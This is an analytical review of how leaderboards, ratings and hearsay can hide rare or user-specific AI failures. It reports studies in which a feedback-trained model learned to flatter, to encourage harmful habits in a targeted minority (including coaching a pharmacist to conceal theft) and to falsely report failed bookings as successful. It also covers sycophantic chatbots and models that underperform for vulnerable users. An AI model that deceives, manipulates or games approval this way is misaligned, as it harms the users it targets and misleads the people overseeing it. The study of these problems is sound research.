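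*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million contests between models on Arena and argued that the platform's rules favoured a few large companies. Companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

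Choosing the best of several scores gives an advantage even if the models are identical, because every score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by secretly submitting the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other developers' models ranked between them on the leaderboard.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that these scores were within each other's margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes its best result. With margins of about 20 points either way, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average. That score would imply that the model beats an equal about 53% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. A 20-point gap represents a trivial difference in quality, but it can move a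 model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

The two sides disagreed about how large the advantage is in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the simulation's assumptions about how much models vary were arbitrary. It estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

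New votes remove the effect of luck, but if a company releases the version that Arena's voters actually prefer, that version will keep its lead on Arena even if another would have been more useful or safer elsewhere. LMArena regards this as a benefit because it believes a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. Whether it benefits other users depends on how closely the voters' preferences match what those users need.

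Companies can also train models on the requests that Arena's visitors send. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. In their own experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from nothing to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions based on Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge in place of human voters. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence about Arena itself, though it shows that a model can learn to do well on one kind of test without improving generally.

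Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every private score and to limit companies to a small number of private versions, for example three at a time. LMArena's preliminary plans included neither change. It said it would mark retired models clearly, label some scores as provisional, and state explicitly that any company could test several versions. The provisional label would apply when a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and would stay until the released model had collected another 2,000 votes.

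Arena has since become a large business that depends partly on the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Arena therefore has a reason to keep AI companies happy, but also to protect its credibility, because companies would be unlikely to pay for ratings that users no longer believed.

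A rare failure would barely affect scores on even a perfectly fair leaderboard of this kind. Suppose a model equals its rivals in every other way but fails badly in one contest out of 1,000 and loses it. Its win rate falls from 50% to 49.95%, which lowers its score by about a third of a point. That change is too small to detect on Arena with margins of error of 20 points. A voter who did not notice the failure might even choose the faulty answer.

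In October 2026, Arena added measures of misbehaviour to its leaderboards, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The measures cover models that take actions nobody requested, misattribute statements or facts, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

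Counting failures separately from the overall score keeps pleasant answers to other requests from offsetting them. A fault that lowers the overall score by a third of a point could be obvious in a separate count if models without that fault almost never fail in the same way. But someone still has to recognise each failure, and a false claim to have finished a task is hard to recognise because the user has just been told there is nothing left to check.

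## Others' opinions set against one's own use

A programmer who sees a coding assistant's 4.6-star rating has often used the assistant already, or soon will. If it seems worse to her than the rating suggests, she has to decide whether to believe the rating or her own impression. Some experimenters have given people both kinds of evidence about the same system, and the most direct of these experiments used route planners.

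### Route planners in an unfamiliar city

In *Modeling the antecedents of system trust*, de Vries and Midden at Eindhoven University of Technology asked Dutch students to send cars across London by the fastest route. Each student used four route planners that looked identical but supposedly worked in different ways. Before using a planner, students read that either a majority or only a minority of people endorsed it. Two planners consistently favoured main roads, while the other two picked at random from a set of possible routes. Students could stake credits on each route, and they rated their trust in each planner before and after using it. They did not know London's traffic, so they could see how a planner behaved but could not judge whether its routes were fast.

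Before using a route planner, students trusted it more if a majority endorsed it. This difference disappeared once they had used a planner that favoured main roads. When the routes were random, trust fell, but students still trusted the planner with majority support more. The paper reports only 24 participants, although its statistics imply 32.

*Assessing technology in the absence of proof* (de Vries, van den Berg and Midden, 2015) reports the same result from a larger set of three experiments, which measured trust by ratings and by the credits people staked. People's own use outweighed other people's endorsements only when it showed a consistent pattern. People also trusted a route planner more if its routes looked sensible on the map.

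The students in the first experiment had learned that a planner consistently favoured main roads, but this did not show that main roads were faster. De Vries and Midden suggest that people who see a regular pattern assume there is a reason for it, such as a detour to avoid roadworks. The students' own experience therefore took the place of other people's opinions, even though it was no better as evidence about the routes.

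Knowledge of a subject can partly replace feedback on how advice turned out. A London taxi driver, for example, could spot a slow route herself. Jones and colleagues found that their participants did not learn to avoid a bad AI assistant without feedback, but they cite earlier studies in which people did adjust to a human adviser's quality without it. In some of these studies, the adviser's guesses were much less accurate than the person's own. However, people often ask a chatbot because they lack knowledge of the subject.

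Other people's opinions can also change what users say about a system without changing what they do. In *Effect of indirect information on system trust and control allocation*, De Vries and Midden (2008) told people that either a majority or a minority held a good or bad opinion of a route planner. Good opinions raised trust and bad ones lowered it, but neither affected whether people chose the route themselves or let the planner choose it. It also made no difference whether a majority or a minority held the opinion.

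In a second experiment, where the planner did not display its routes, the size of the group that endorsed it affected both trust and use. De Vries and Midden think the visible routes in the first experiment gave people something else to judge by. If so, popularity should matter most to people who cannot yet see how a tool behaves, such as those choosing a chatbot in an app store.

How this applies to a tool that fails irregularly depends on how often the tool fails. Suppose one in five of a coding assistant's answers looks odd. A programmer will see about four odd answers in her first 20 uses and may find no pattern in them. If she behaves like the students with random routes, she will keep relying on other people's opinions of the assistant, even if those people cannot make sense of it either.

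If an assistant fails only once in 1,000 uses, someone who uses it 20 times will almost certainly see no failure. The assistant will look consistent to her, so her own impression will probably displace other people's opinions, including any doubts about it. The same could happen to a person with kidney disease whose chatbot recommends ibuprofen every time she asks, even though that advice is wrong for her.

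### Combining two people's experience

The route planner experiments compare the two sources but do not describe how a person combines them. Guo and colleagues propose a formula for this, based on Beta updating, in their study of pairs who worked with two drones and heard each other's ratings. A person's trust in a drone, *t*, is G/(G + B), where G and B are the person's counts of good and bad experiences with the drone.

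After a session with the drone, the person updates both counts:

- G rises by s × p
- B rises by f × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the drone's decisions that were correct, and s and f measure how strongly this person responds to successes and failures.

When the partner reports a trust rating R for the drone, only one count changes:

- If R is above t, G rises by ŝ × T × (R − t)
- If R is below t, B rises by f̂ × T × (t − R)

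T is the person's trust in the partner, and ŝ and f̂ measure how strongly the person responds to good and bad news from others. A rating therefore has more effect when it comes from someone the person trusts and when it differs more from the person's own view.

Suppose someone starts with G = 6 and B = 4, so their trust is 0.6. They use the drone for a session in which it gets nine out of ten decisions right. If s and f are both 2, G rises by 1.8 and B by 0.2, and their trust becomes 7.8/12, or 0.65. Their partner then uses the drone and rates it only 0.35. If T is 0.8 and f̂ is 5, B rises by 5 × 0.8 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 1.2, and trust falls to 7.8/13.2, or 0.59. If they trusted their partner half as much, their trust in the drone would fall only to 0.62.

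In this model, experience makes people harder to influence. Someone with ten times the counts, G = 78 and B = 42, also has a trust of 0.65, but the same rating lowers it only to 0.64. A colleague's low opinion would therefore have much less effect on a programmer who has used an assistant for a year than on one who started last week.

The model also shows how a rating can hide a rare failure. Suppose a programmer's trust in an assistant is 0.90. Her colleague lost some files to it last month but still finds it very useful and rates it 0.95. In the model, her trust rises because 0.95 is higher than 0.90. She might have reacted very differently if the colleague had told her about the lost files, but the model has no term for that.

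Guo and colleagues found that including the partner's ratings improved the model's predictions for both drones. For the less accurate drone, the model's typical error was 0.082 with those ratings, compared with 0.107 for a version based only on direct experience.

This is not very surprising, because participants rated the drone they had not just used straight after hearing their partner's rating of it, with no other new information. A model based only on direct experience predicts no change at that point, so it will do worse if people move even slightly towards that rating. The test is also far from the conditions in which rare failures go unnoticed. The worse drone made about four mistakes in every ten decisions, and after each session the screen showed participants how many decisions their own drone had got right.

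### Why one's own outcomes count for more

If other people's experience is as informative as one's own, it should have as much influence. Simonsohn, Karlsson and colleagues (2008) tested this in *The tree of experience in the forest of information*. Seventy-two students in Gothenburg played a game in sessions of 12, split into groups of four. Each student chose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned more when the group's lowest number was higher, but choosing far above that number cost money, so one low choice reduced the others' earnings.

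After each of the ten rounds, students saw all 12 choices, and the computer then randomly assigned the students to new groups. Choices made in other groups were therefore just as useful for predicting the next round as choices made in a student's own group. Yet students responded about twice as strongly to the choices in their own group.

Simonsohn and colleagues give an example in which ten of the 11 other players chose seven and one chose one. The chance of meeting the low chooser in the next round is 27%. People who give double weight to their own group will act as if the chance were 40% if they had just been in a group with that player, and 21% if they only saw the choice on the screen.

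Rare failures of AI tools could produce the same split. If a coding assistant deletes one programmer's files in an office of 40, she may become too wary of it, and her 39 colleagues may not be wary enough. The rarer the failure, the larger the share of users who only hear about it, so giving too little weight to other people's outcomes is the more common mistake. It also cost students money in the game. Simonsohn and colleagues calculate that a student who weighted all choices equally would have earned about 82 Swedish crowns, compared with the actual average of 73.

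In two further experiments, people played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or take advantage of the other. Only the behaviour of a player's latest opponent had a statistically significant effect on what that player did next. Inattention does not explain this, because players in one experiment remembered how often everyone had cooperated almost as accurately as how often their own opponents had, and players in the other wrote down everyone's choices after every round. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out any influence from other people's games, but knowing what had happened to others was not enough to make people treat it like their own experience.

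This seems to conflict with Gutoreva and Ludvig's gambling experiments, in which people gave outcomes about the same weight whether they drew them themselves or watched a partner draw them. But those people learned about each gamble from one source at a time. The preference for one's own outcomes may appear mainly when people have both sources and must weigh one against the other.

Simonsohn and colleagues give a real example of people discounting a disaster that happened to others. Many American workers hold much of their retirement savings in their employer's shares, so they could lose their job and savings together. A study found that after the troubles at Enron, Global Crossing and Kmart, workers at other companies hardly changed how much they invested in their own employer.

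People also give too little weight to other people's opinions. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discount advice relative to their own view, and explained that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. *Seeking advice* calls this discounting the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice, even though averaging one's own estimate with the adviser's usually gives a more accurate answer. A star rating includes no reasons, so if Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation is right, users should be especially inclined to discount it when it contradicts their own impression.

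People benefit less from additional advisers than they should. According to Yaniv et al. (2012), people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If everyone's estimates were independent and equally accurate, two other opinions should get two thirds of the weight and eight should get eight ninths. The constant weight resembles the finding that the size of the majority did not matter to people who could see a route planner's routes.

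Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form opinions of advisers quickly, and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. If a programmer recommends an assistant that then deletes a colleague's files, the colleague may ignore her next recommendation. In Guo and colleagues' model, her loss of credibility would be a fall in T, and it would weaken her warnings as much as her praise.

A different kind of advice is another person's own answer to the same question, rather than their opinion of the AI. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people made decisions with an AI model and also saw second opinions from human peers. They relied on the AI less, especially when the peers often disagreed with it. They accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, so the second opinions did not significantly improve how appropriately they relied on it. A second answer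 can expose a mistake that nobody has reported before, but someone has to do the task again each time.

### When hearsay outlasts experience

Although all this suggests that people who have used a tool will pay little attention to what others say about it, hearsay about a person can still influence people who have plenty of direct evidence. Zarolia, Weisbuch and McRae (2017) studied this with a money game in *Influence of Indirect Information on Interpersonal Trust Despite Direct Information*. In each round, participants could keep a small sum or pass it to a partner. Passing it increased the sum, and the partner could then return a share or keep everything. Some partners shared in 75% of rounds and others in 25%.

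Participants also read a brief story about each partner, which might describe him as trustworthy or untrustworthy. One untrustworthy partner, for example, had stolen from a tip jar. The stories were unrelated to how the partners played. In every round, participants saw what the partner did or would have done. The table shows how often participants passed the money on.

| Study | When participants saw the story | Good story | Bad story | Good story, last block | Bad story, last block |
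|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 people) | In every round | 60% | 32% | 53% | 38% |
| 2 (45 people) | Once, at the start | 56% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| 3 (61 people) | Once, after 12 rounds per partner | 64% | 42% | 60% | 46% |
| 4 (232 people) | Once, at the start, with only one partner | 61% | 34% | 58% | 32% |

In the first three studies, the stories mattered less as the game went on, but they still made a difference in the last block, which had four rounds with each partner. In the second study, that difference was only seven percentage points. Partners' actual behaviour mattered in every study, so participants were also learning from experience.

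The fourth study has the most striking result because participants had only one partner to keep track of. They trusted the partner in 44% of rounds when the partner had a bad story but shared 75% of the time, and in 40% when the partner had a good story but shared only 25% of the time. A few sentences of irrelevant hearsay almost cancelled out a threefold difference in how often the partners shared.

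Hearsay also changed what people thought they had experienced. In the first study, participants estimated that partners had shared 36% of the time if the stories about them were bad and 48% if the stories were good, although the true rates were the same. Someone who has read that a chatbot is unreliable might similarly remember more of its mistakes than someone who has heard it praised.

Zarolia and colleagues argue that other people's opinions and personal experience influence people in different ways. People remember roughly how often a partner shared, and they also form an impression of his character, which a single story can shape. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI tools. Few people would think a route planner has a character, but a chatbot that apologises and makes jokes may seem to have one.

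Bad news may be especially persuasive. Bozoyan and Vogt (2016), in *The Impact of Third-Party Information on Trust*, asked people to imagine buying concert tickets from a stranger online after hearing something about the seller. Any negative report made them less willing to pay, whether it came from a friend or a stranger and whether it was first-hand or gossip. Praise made them more willing only if it came from a friend. These buyers had no experience of the seller, so the study does not show whether bad news would still matter after several good purchases.

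### How the findings fit together

People can give extra weight to their own outcomes and still be influenced by other people's. The students in Gothenburg responded to choices in other groups, but only half as strongly. In Yechiam and colleagues' gambling experiments, people who saw a partner's results took more risks.

Experience erased the effect of endorsements for some route planners, but stories about partners still influenced people after 20 rounds of direct evidence. One reason may be that the partners were inconsistent. A partner who shares three times out of four still takes all the money the other time, and someone who has heard that he is a thief can see that as proof. The random route planners left similar room for interpretation, and people kept following endorsements of those too. If so, other people's opinions keep their influence when someone's own experience is mixed enough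 to fit more than one explanation.

The content of what others say probably matters as well. The endorsements reported only that other people approved or disapproved of a planner, whereas the stories described something a partner had done. A programmer who has used a coding assistant for months without trouble may give little weight to a colleague's low rating of it, but a story about deleted files could still make her start keeping backups. None of the experiments compared a general verdict with a specific account of the same system, so they do not test this directly.

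### An experiment that is missing

No experiment has turned up in which people use an AI tool that fails rarely, or only for some users, and also learn how it has performed for others. Jones and colleagues had people use an AI assistant but gave them no social information, and did not test rare failures. Guo and colleagues provided both experience and social information, but their drones failed often and in the same way for everyone. The route planner experiments also provided both, but participants could not tell good routes from bad ones.

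In a suitable experiment, each participant could do 100 short tasks with an AI tool. For half of the participants, the tool would fail at random in 1% of uses. In the other half, one person in 20 would make a particular kind of request and the tool would fail in 20% of that person's uses, but it would never fail for the rest. The average failure rate would be 1% in both groups. The researchers would record who stopped using the tool, how people rated it and which failures they reported. They would need real responses because, if they invented them, they would have to decide how many failures people notice and report.

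A second, larger group would then use the same tools. Some would see the first group's choices, some its ratings, some its failure reports, and some nothing. Half would learn the right answer after every task, and the rest only occasionally. The researchers could put a third of this group in the vulnerable position, compared with one in 20 of the first group. This would give them enough vulnerable people to study without changing how rare such users seem in the ratings and reports.

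An experiment with three groups of users (those facing random failures, those who are vulnerable and those who are unaffected), four kinds of social information and two levels of feedback would have 24 conditions. Detecting a fall in reliance from 60% to 45% between two conditions takes about 170 people in each, or about 4,100 in total. That is almost ten times as many as in the largest experiment by Jones and colleagues. A failure rate of 1% is not very rare, but at one in 1,000, too few people would see a random failure in 100 uses to allow a comparison with people who had seen none.

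The researchers would need to measure both trust and reliance, since opinions about a route planner changed one without changing the other. They could measure reliance by recording how often people accepted the tool's answers near the end, counting right and wrong answers separately. Without separate counts, a report that drove everyone away from a useful tool would look like a success. They could also show the social information to some people at the start and to others after 50 tasks, to test whether a warning still works once the tool seems dependable.

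## Tools that fail only some users, or fail in ways users like

Someone who likes a chatbot's harmful advice sees no failure to report, and will probably keep using the chatbot and recommend it to friends. If it gives the friends good advice, they will have no reason to doubt the recommendation. Researchers have produced this combination in simulations, and parts of it also appear in real conversations.

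### Training a chatbot to win approval

Companies can train chatbots on users' reactions, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks. This feedback is free, and it should make a chatbot more helpful as long as users approve of helpful answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when some users approve of harmful answers.

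The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. It talked to users simulated by AI models, which also rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the top conversations and away from the bottom ones, then repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

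In one setting, the model acted as a therapy chatbot for people with problems such as gambling, smoking or theft. When every simulated user liked being encouraged to continue the behavior, the model learned to encourage it within a few rounds of training. One simulated user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling the pharmacy's medicines to pay for lottery tickets. The model called the plan clever and explained how to hide it.

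Many real people who want to stop gambling would dislike such a reply. The researchers therefore ran the training again with only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' bad habits while behaving properly with the other 98%.

A made-up example shows why training would favour this. Suppose ordinary users rate a sound reply 7 out of 10 and a harmful one 2, while gameable users rate a sound reply 5 and a harmful one 9.

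| Chatbot's behaviour | Ordinary users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound replies to everyone | 7 | 5 | 6.96 |
| Harmful replies to everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Harmful replies to gameable users only | 7 | 9 | 7.04 |

The chatbot gets its highest average rating by harming 2% of its users, so anyone comparing average ratings would mistake the harmful version for a slight improvement. When a seller cheats only foreign buyers, those buyers leave bad ratings, but none of the chatbot's users are dissatisfied, including those it harms.

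### How the model told users apart

The main experiment gave the model notes about each user, similar to the memory some chatbots keep from past conversations. The notes portrayed gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. Because these notes were a strong hint, Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, this time with half the users gameable.

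Without any notes, the model learned even faster if users' opening messages made the difference fairly clear. If the messages made the difference hard to see, the model did poorly when it could reply only once but did well when it could reply twice. In another version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to treat users who liked red as gameable and users who liked blue as not gameable.

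When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, the model could distinguish them only by their later replies. In this setup, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The result with colours means that even a friend with the same illness may differ from the user in a detail the model has learned to use, and neither would have reason to suspect that this detail matters.

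However, a model needs much stronger evidence to pick out a small minority than to separate two equal groups. With the ratings in the table, a harmful reply raises the model's expected rating only if the user is more than 56% likely to be gameable. A slight hint is enough if half of all users are gameable, but if only 2% are, the model needs a cue about 61 times as common among gameable users as among others. The result for the 2% came from explicit notes, so it doesn't show that a model could find such a small group from tone alone.

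Standard public tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem. The model trained with 2% of users gameable scored about the same as before training, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that set off its harmful behaviour. A worried friend could also miss the problem, because if she asks the same question from her own account, where the chatbot has different notes, she may get a good answer.

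The remedies that the researchers tried were only partly successful. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data improved the models' test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings but backfired in one where the chatbot booked tickets with a tool that always failed. Instead of learning to tell users that their booking had succeeded, as it did without the filter, the model learned to talk them out of the trip. Users would eventually discover a a false booking, but those persuaded not to travel may never know that anything went wrong.

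Williams and colleagues simulated their users and decided in advance how the gameable ones would rate harmful replies. They also found harmful behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but even these were small compared with the models behind today's leading chatbots. The experiments show that training a model on user approval can teach it to target particular users with harmful replies, but they don't show that any commercial chatbot has learned to do this.

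Later evidence suggests a weaker incentive in at least one real training system. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of real Claude conversations, also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict which of several answers people would prefer and are often used to train chatbots. The researchers generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers that the preference model rated highest made little difference to how often the chatbot did so, which means the ratings neither strongly favoured such answers nor screened them out.

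A model trained on feedback from paid raters should also have less opportunity to target individuals than one trained on feedback from users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### Answers that are worse for some groups

A chatbot can also serve some users worse than others without pleasing anyone. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short description of a user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate when the user was described as less educated or as a non-native English speaker. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with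 3.6% when there was no description. Some of its refusals mocked the user's English.

Those models are now old, and the descriptions were partly caricatures written by AI. People also seldom introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, but they do reveal something about themselves by how they write. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, turned real Chinese requests for writing help into English of varying fluency and gave 5,000 of these to 34 models. They scored five aspects of each request, such as vocabulary and organisation, on a four-point scale. Each extra point on one aspect was associated with an answer that was typically 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale.

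For comparison, making a model ten times larger improved its answers by about 0.21 points. If every step on the scale has the same effect, the difference between very poor and excellent on a single aspect would be 0.12 to 0.42 points. The upper end of that range is twice the improvement from the larger model.

The models mostly did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but a poorly organised request tended to get a poorly organised answer. This is especially unfortunate for someone who asks for help with a letter because their English is weak, since they are also less likely to notice a poor letter. Some of the effect may have little to do with language, because one of the five aspects was how well the request developed its ideas, and a vague request gives a model less to work with. The quality scores also came from an AI judge that agreed only moderately with people.

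Differences between whole languages can be larger. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots answered news questions over 14 days. On average, they were right 91.3% of the time for the United States and Canada but 79.3% for Hindi, the worst category for every model. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, scored 96.6% for the United States and Canada and 90.0% for Hindi. Its gap was smaller than average, but it still made about three times as many mistakes in Hindi.

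A chatbot's average accuracy drops little when it does worse for only a small group of users. If 5% of its users ask in Hindi and the rest get the accuracy measured for North America, its overall accuracy is 90.7%, only 0.6 points lower than if everyone asked in English. A Hindi speaker who checks the answers will find that about one in five is wrong and can judge the chatbot correctly, but one who relies on its reputation among English speakers will expect less than half that error rate.

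Which users are at a disadvantage depends on the model. *XLGoBench* (2026) tested models on algorithmic problems in several languages and found the largest gaps in Tamil and Telugu, but the Chinese model GLM-5.1 did at least as well in Chinese as in English.

Dialect can matter too. According to *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), several small models often failed questions in African American or Singaporean English that they had answered correctly in standard American English. Their accuracy on these questions fell by 5 to 20 percentage points on two of the tests. This measure exaggerates the difference because it leaves out questions that the models got right only in the dialect. Accuracy across all questions also fell, but by less.

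A tool can also be equally accurate on average for two groups of users but get different questions wrong for each. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), four models answered 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English. None was significantly more accurate in either language. Yet each model got between 14% and 20% of the questions right in only one language, with about as many right only in Persian as right only in English. Some of these answers might also have changed if the researchers had asked twice in the same language. Either way, a student who asks in Persian can't assume an answer is right because a classmate got the right one in English.

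### Flattery that people rate highly

All these users would have reason to complain if they knew that their answers were worse, but people whose chatbot flatters them or agrees with them too readily may never feel that anything is wrong. AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and its effects on people. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all 2,000 posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

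The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four such posts and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. The first of these two experiments also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

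In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The 2025 preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, describes the set-up. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4o from before the update that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery. Its instructions were to treat some participants' behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other participants' behaviour as unreasonable and unacceptable.

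Participants said whether they should apologise, try to put things right or change something about themselves. The researchers combined these answers into a measure of willingness to repair the conflict. The table compares people who got a flattering reply with people who got a critical one.

| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rating of the reply's quality |
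|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower | 9% higher |
| Imagined conflict, varied source (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower | 15% higher |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower | 9% higher |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received critical ones.

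In the first and third experiments, people trusted the flattering AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. People often described the AI as fair or objective, at about the same rate whether it was flattering or critical. So someone who hears from a colleague that a chatbot gives honest, unbiased advice can't tell whether it challenged the colleague or just agreed.

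Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated its quality lower than those who thought a person had written it. But the reply changed their view of the conflict just as much.

The experiments compared flattery with criticism, so some of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking the critical replies. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. The live chats were about real conflicts, and nobody had established who was at fault in them. Some participants may have owed no apology, so the critical chatbot may have given them bad advice.

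The imagined conflicts are better evidence that people prefer bad advice, because the forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong. But the researchers measured only what people intended to do immediately after one reply. Over several months, a person might learn from friends or the other party that the chatbot's advice had been too kind.

### Approval in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* has evidence from ordinary use. Researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto used AI models to label 1.5 million December 2025 conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or government agencies were secretly following them. In others, it declared a user's partner toxic, or wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word.

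Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate of moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% in those about software development. A programmer's good experience with Claude at work is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its marriage advice.

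The labels mostly measure potential harm. The researchers compare this to a doctor's position, since a doctor could easily mislead a patient but usually doesn't. For example, someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may get exactly what they wanted to say. The researchers also looked for evidence of actual distortion, and found signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions against the user's own values in 0.018%.

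To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers labelled more than 500,000 others that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings for such conversations with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the labels indicated | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | Above average |
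| The user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| The user had made value judgements or acted against their own values | Below average |

People who had sent messages written by Claude sometimes came back to say they regretted it. A recurring complaint was "it wasn't me", because the message had not sounded like them. People who had adopted a false belief were more likely to thank Claude, because they believed it had helped them discover the truth.

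This difference affects how a company should look for harm. Suppose users have rated 100,000 conversations, 80% of them with a thumbs-up. In 100 conversations, the user acted on bad advice and regretted it, and 40% of these got a thumbs-up. In another 100, the user adopted a false belief, and 90% of these got a thumbs-up. If staff read all 20,000 conversations with a thumbs-down, they will find 60 cases of regret but only 10 of false belief. If they instead read 20,000 rated conversations chosen at random, they will find about 20 of each. Reading complaints is therefore better than random sampling for finding harm that users regret, but worse for finding harm that pleases them.

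The contrast between beliefs and actions is partly a result of how the labels work. Regret was one of the signs that a user had acted against their own values, so users with that label would be less satisfied. Gratitude for a new insight could likewise be a sign that someone had adopted a false belief. A person who acted on bad advice and never regretted it would be hard to identify, so the true approval rate for harmful actions could be higher than the measured rate.

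Automated labels are also unreliable for rare events. More than 95% of the AI's labels were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, but one level can be the difference between moderate and severe. At a rate of 0.076%, about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations would be labeled severe. If the AI wrongly gave this label to one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those would be mistakes. The researchers do not claim that their figures are precise, and they found some clear errors. For example, the AI sometimes reported that users were treating Claude as their master when the users had told Claude to call them master.

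Other errors would make the figures too low. The initial screening missed roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they could not follow someone who acted on Claude's advice and complained about it a week later, or only to a friend.

The ratings are voluntary, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. But the ratings show that people who have harmful conversations can still like them.

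The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during 2025, especially from about June. The researchers could not establish why. One possibility they mention is that as Claude got better at ordinary tasks, fewer people left ratings because of simple mistakes. Conversations that distort people's judgement would then make up a larger share of those rated, even if they hadn't become more common.

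### When harmed users recommend the tool

Suppose a man quarrels with his sister and asks a chatbot who was right. It says he was, although most people who heard the story would disagree. He feels better, gives the answer a thumbs-up and tells a colleague the chatbot is good at this kind of thing. She asks it about an argument with her neighbour, and it takes her side too. Her experience confirms what he told her, and each has good reason to think the other's opinion is independent, but they agree only because the chatbot flattered them both.

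The colleague might instead get excellent advice if the chatbot misleads only a few people, as in the simulations by Williams et al. She would then agree with his recommendation for a different reason, and her experience would be a poor guide to his. The people the chatbot harms are best placed to detect the failure, but in this case they are also its most satisfied users.

The number of people using the chatbot would not reveal the problem either. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of research on delusions linked to AI, cites a study in which people talked to chatbots longer when the chatbots endorsed their delusions. People with strong delusions may have more to say, so the finding does not show that the endorsement kept them talking. But a company that treats time spent as a sign of quality would count these conversations as a success.

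If none of the affected users notice the harm, more users will not produce a true report of it, so someone else has to recognise it. The man's sister can see that he has not apologised, but she may not know that he asked a chatbot. A friend who hears only that the chatbot gave him good advice can't help either. If he shows the friend the whole conversation, she can judge the answer for herself, as readers of the Reddit forum judged the quarrels that the models got wrong.

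## Reports of specific failures

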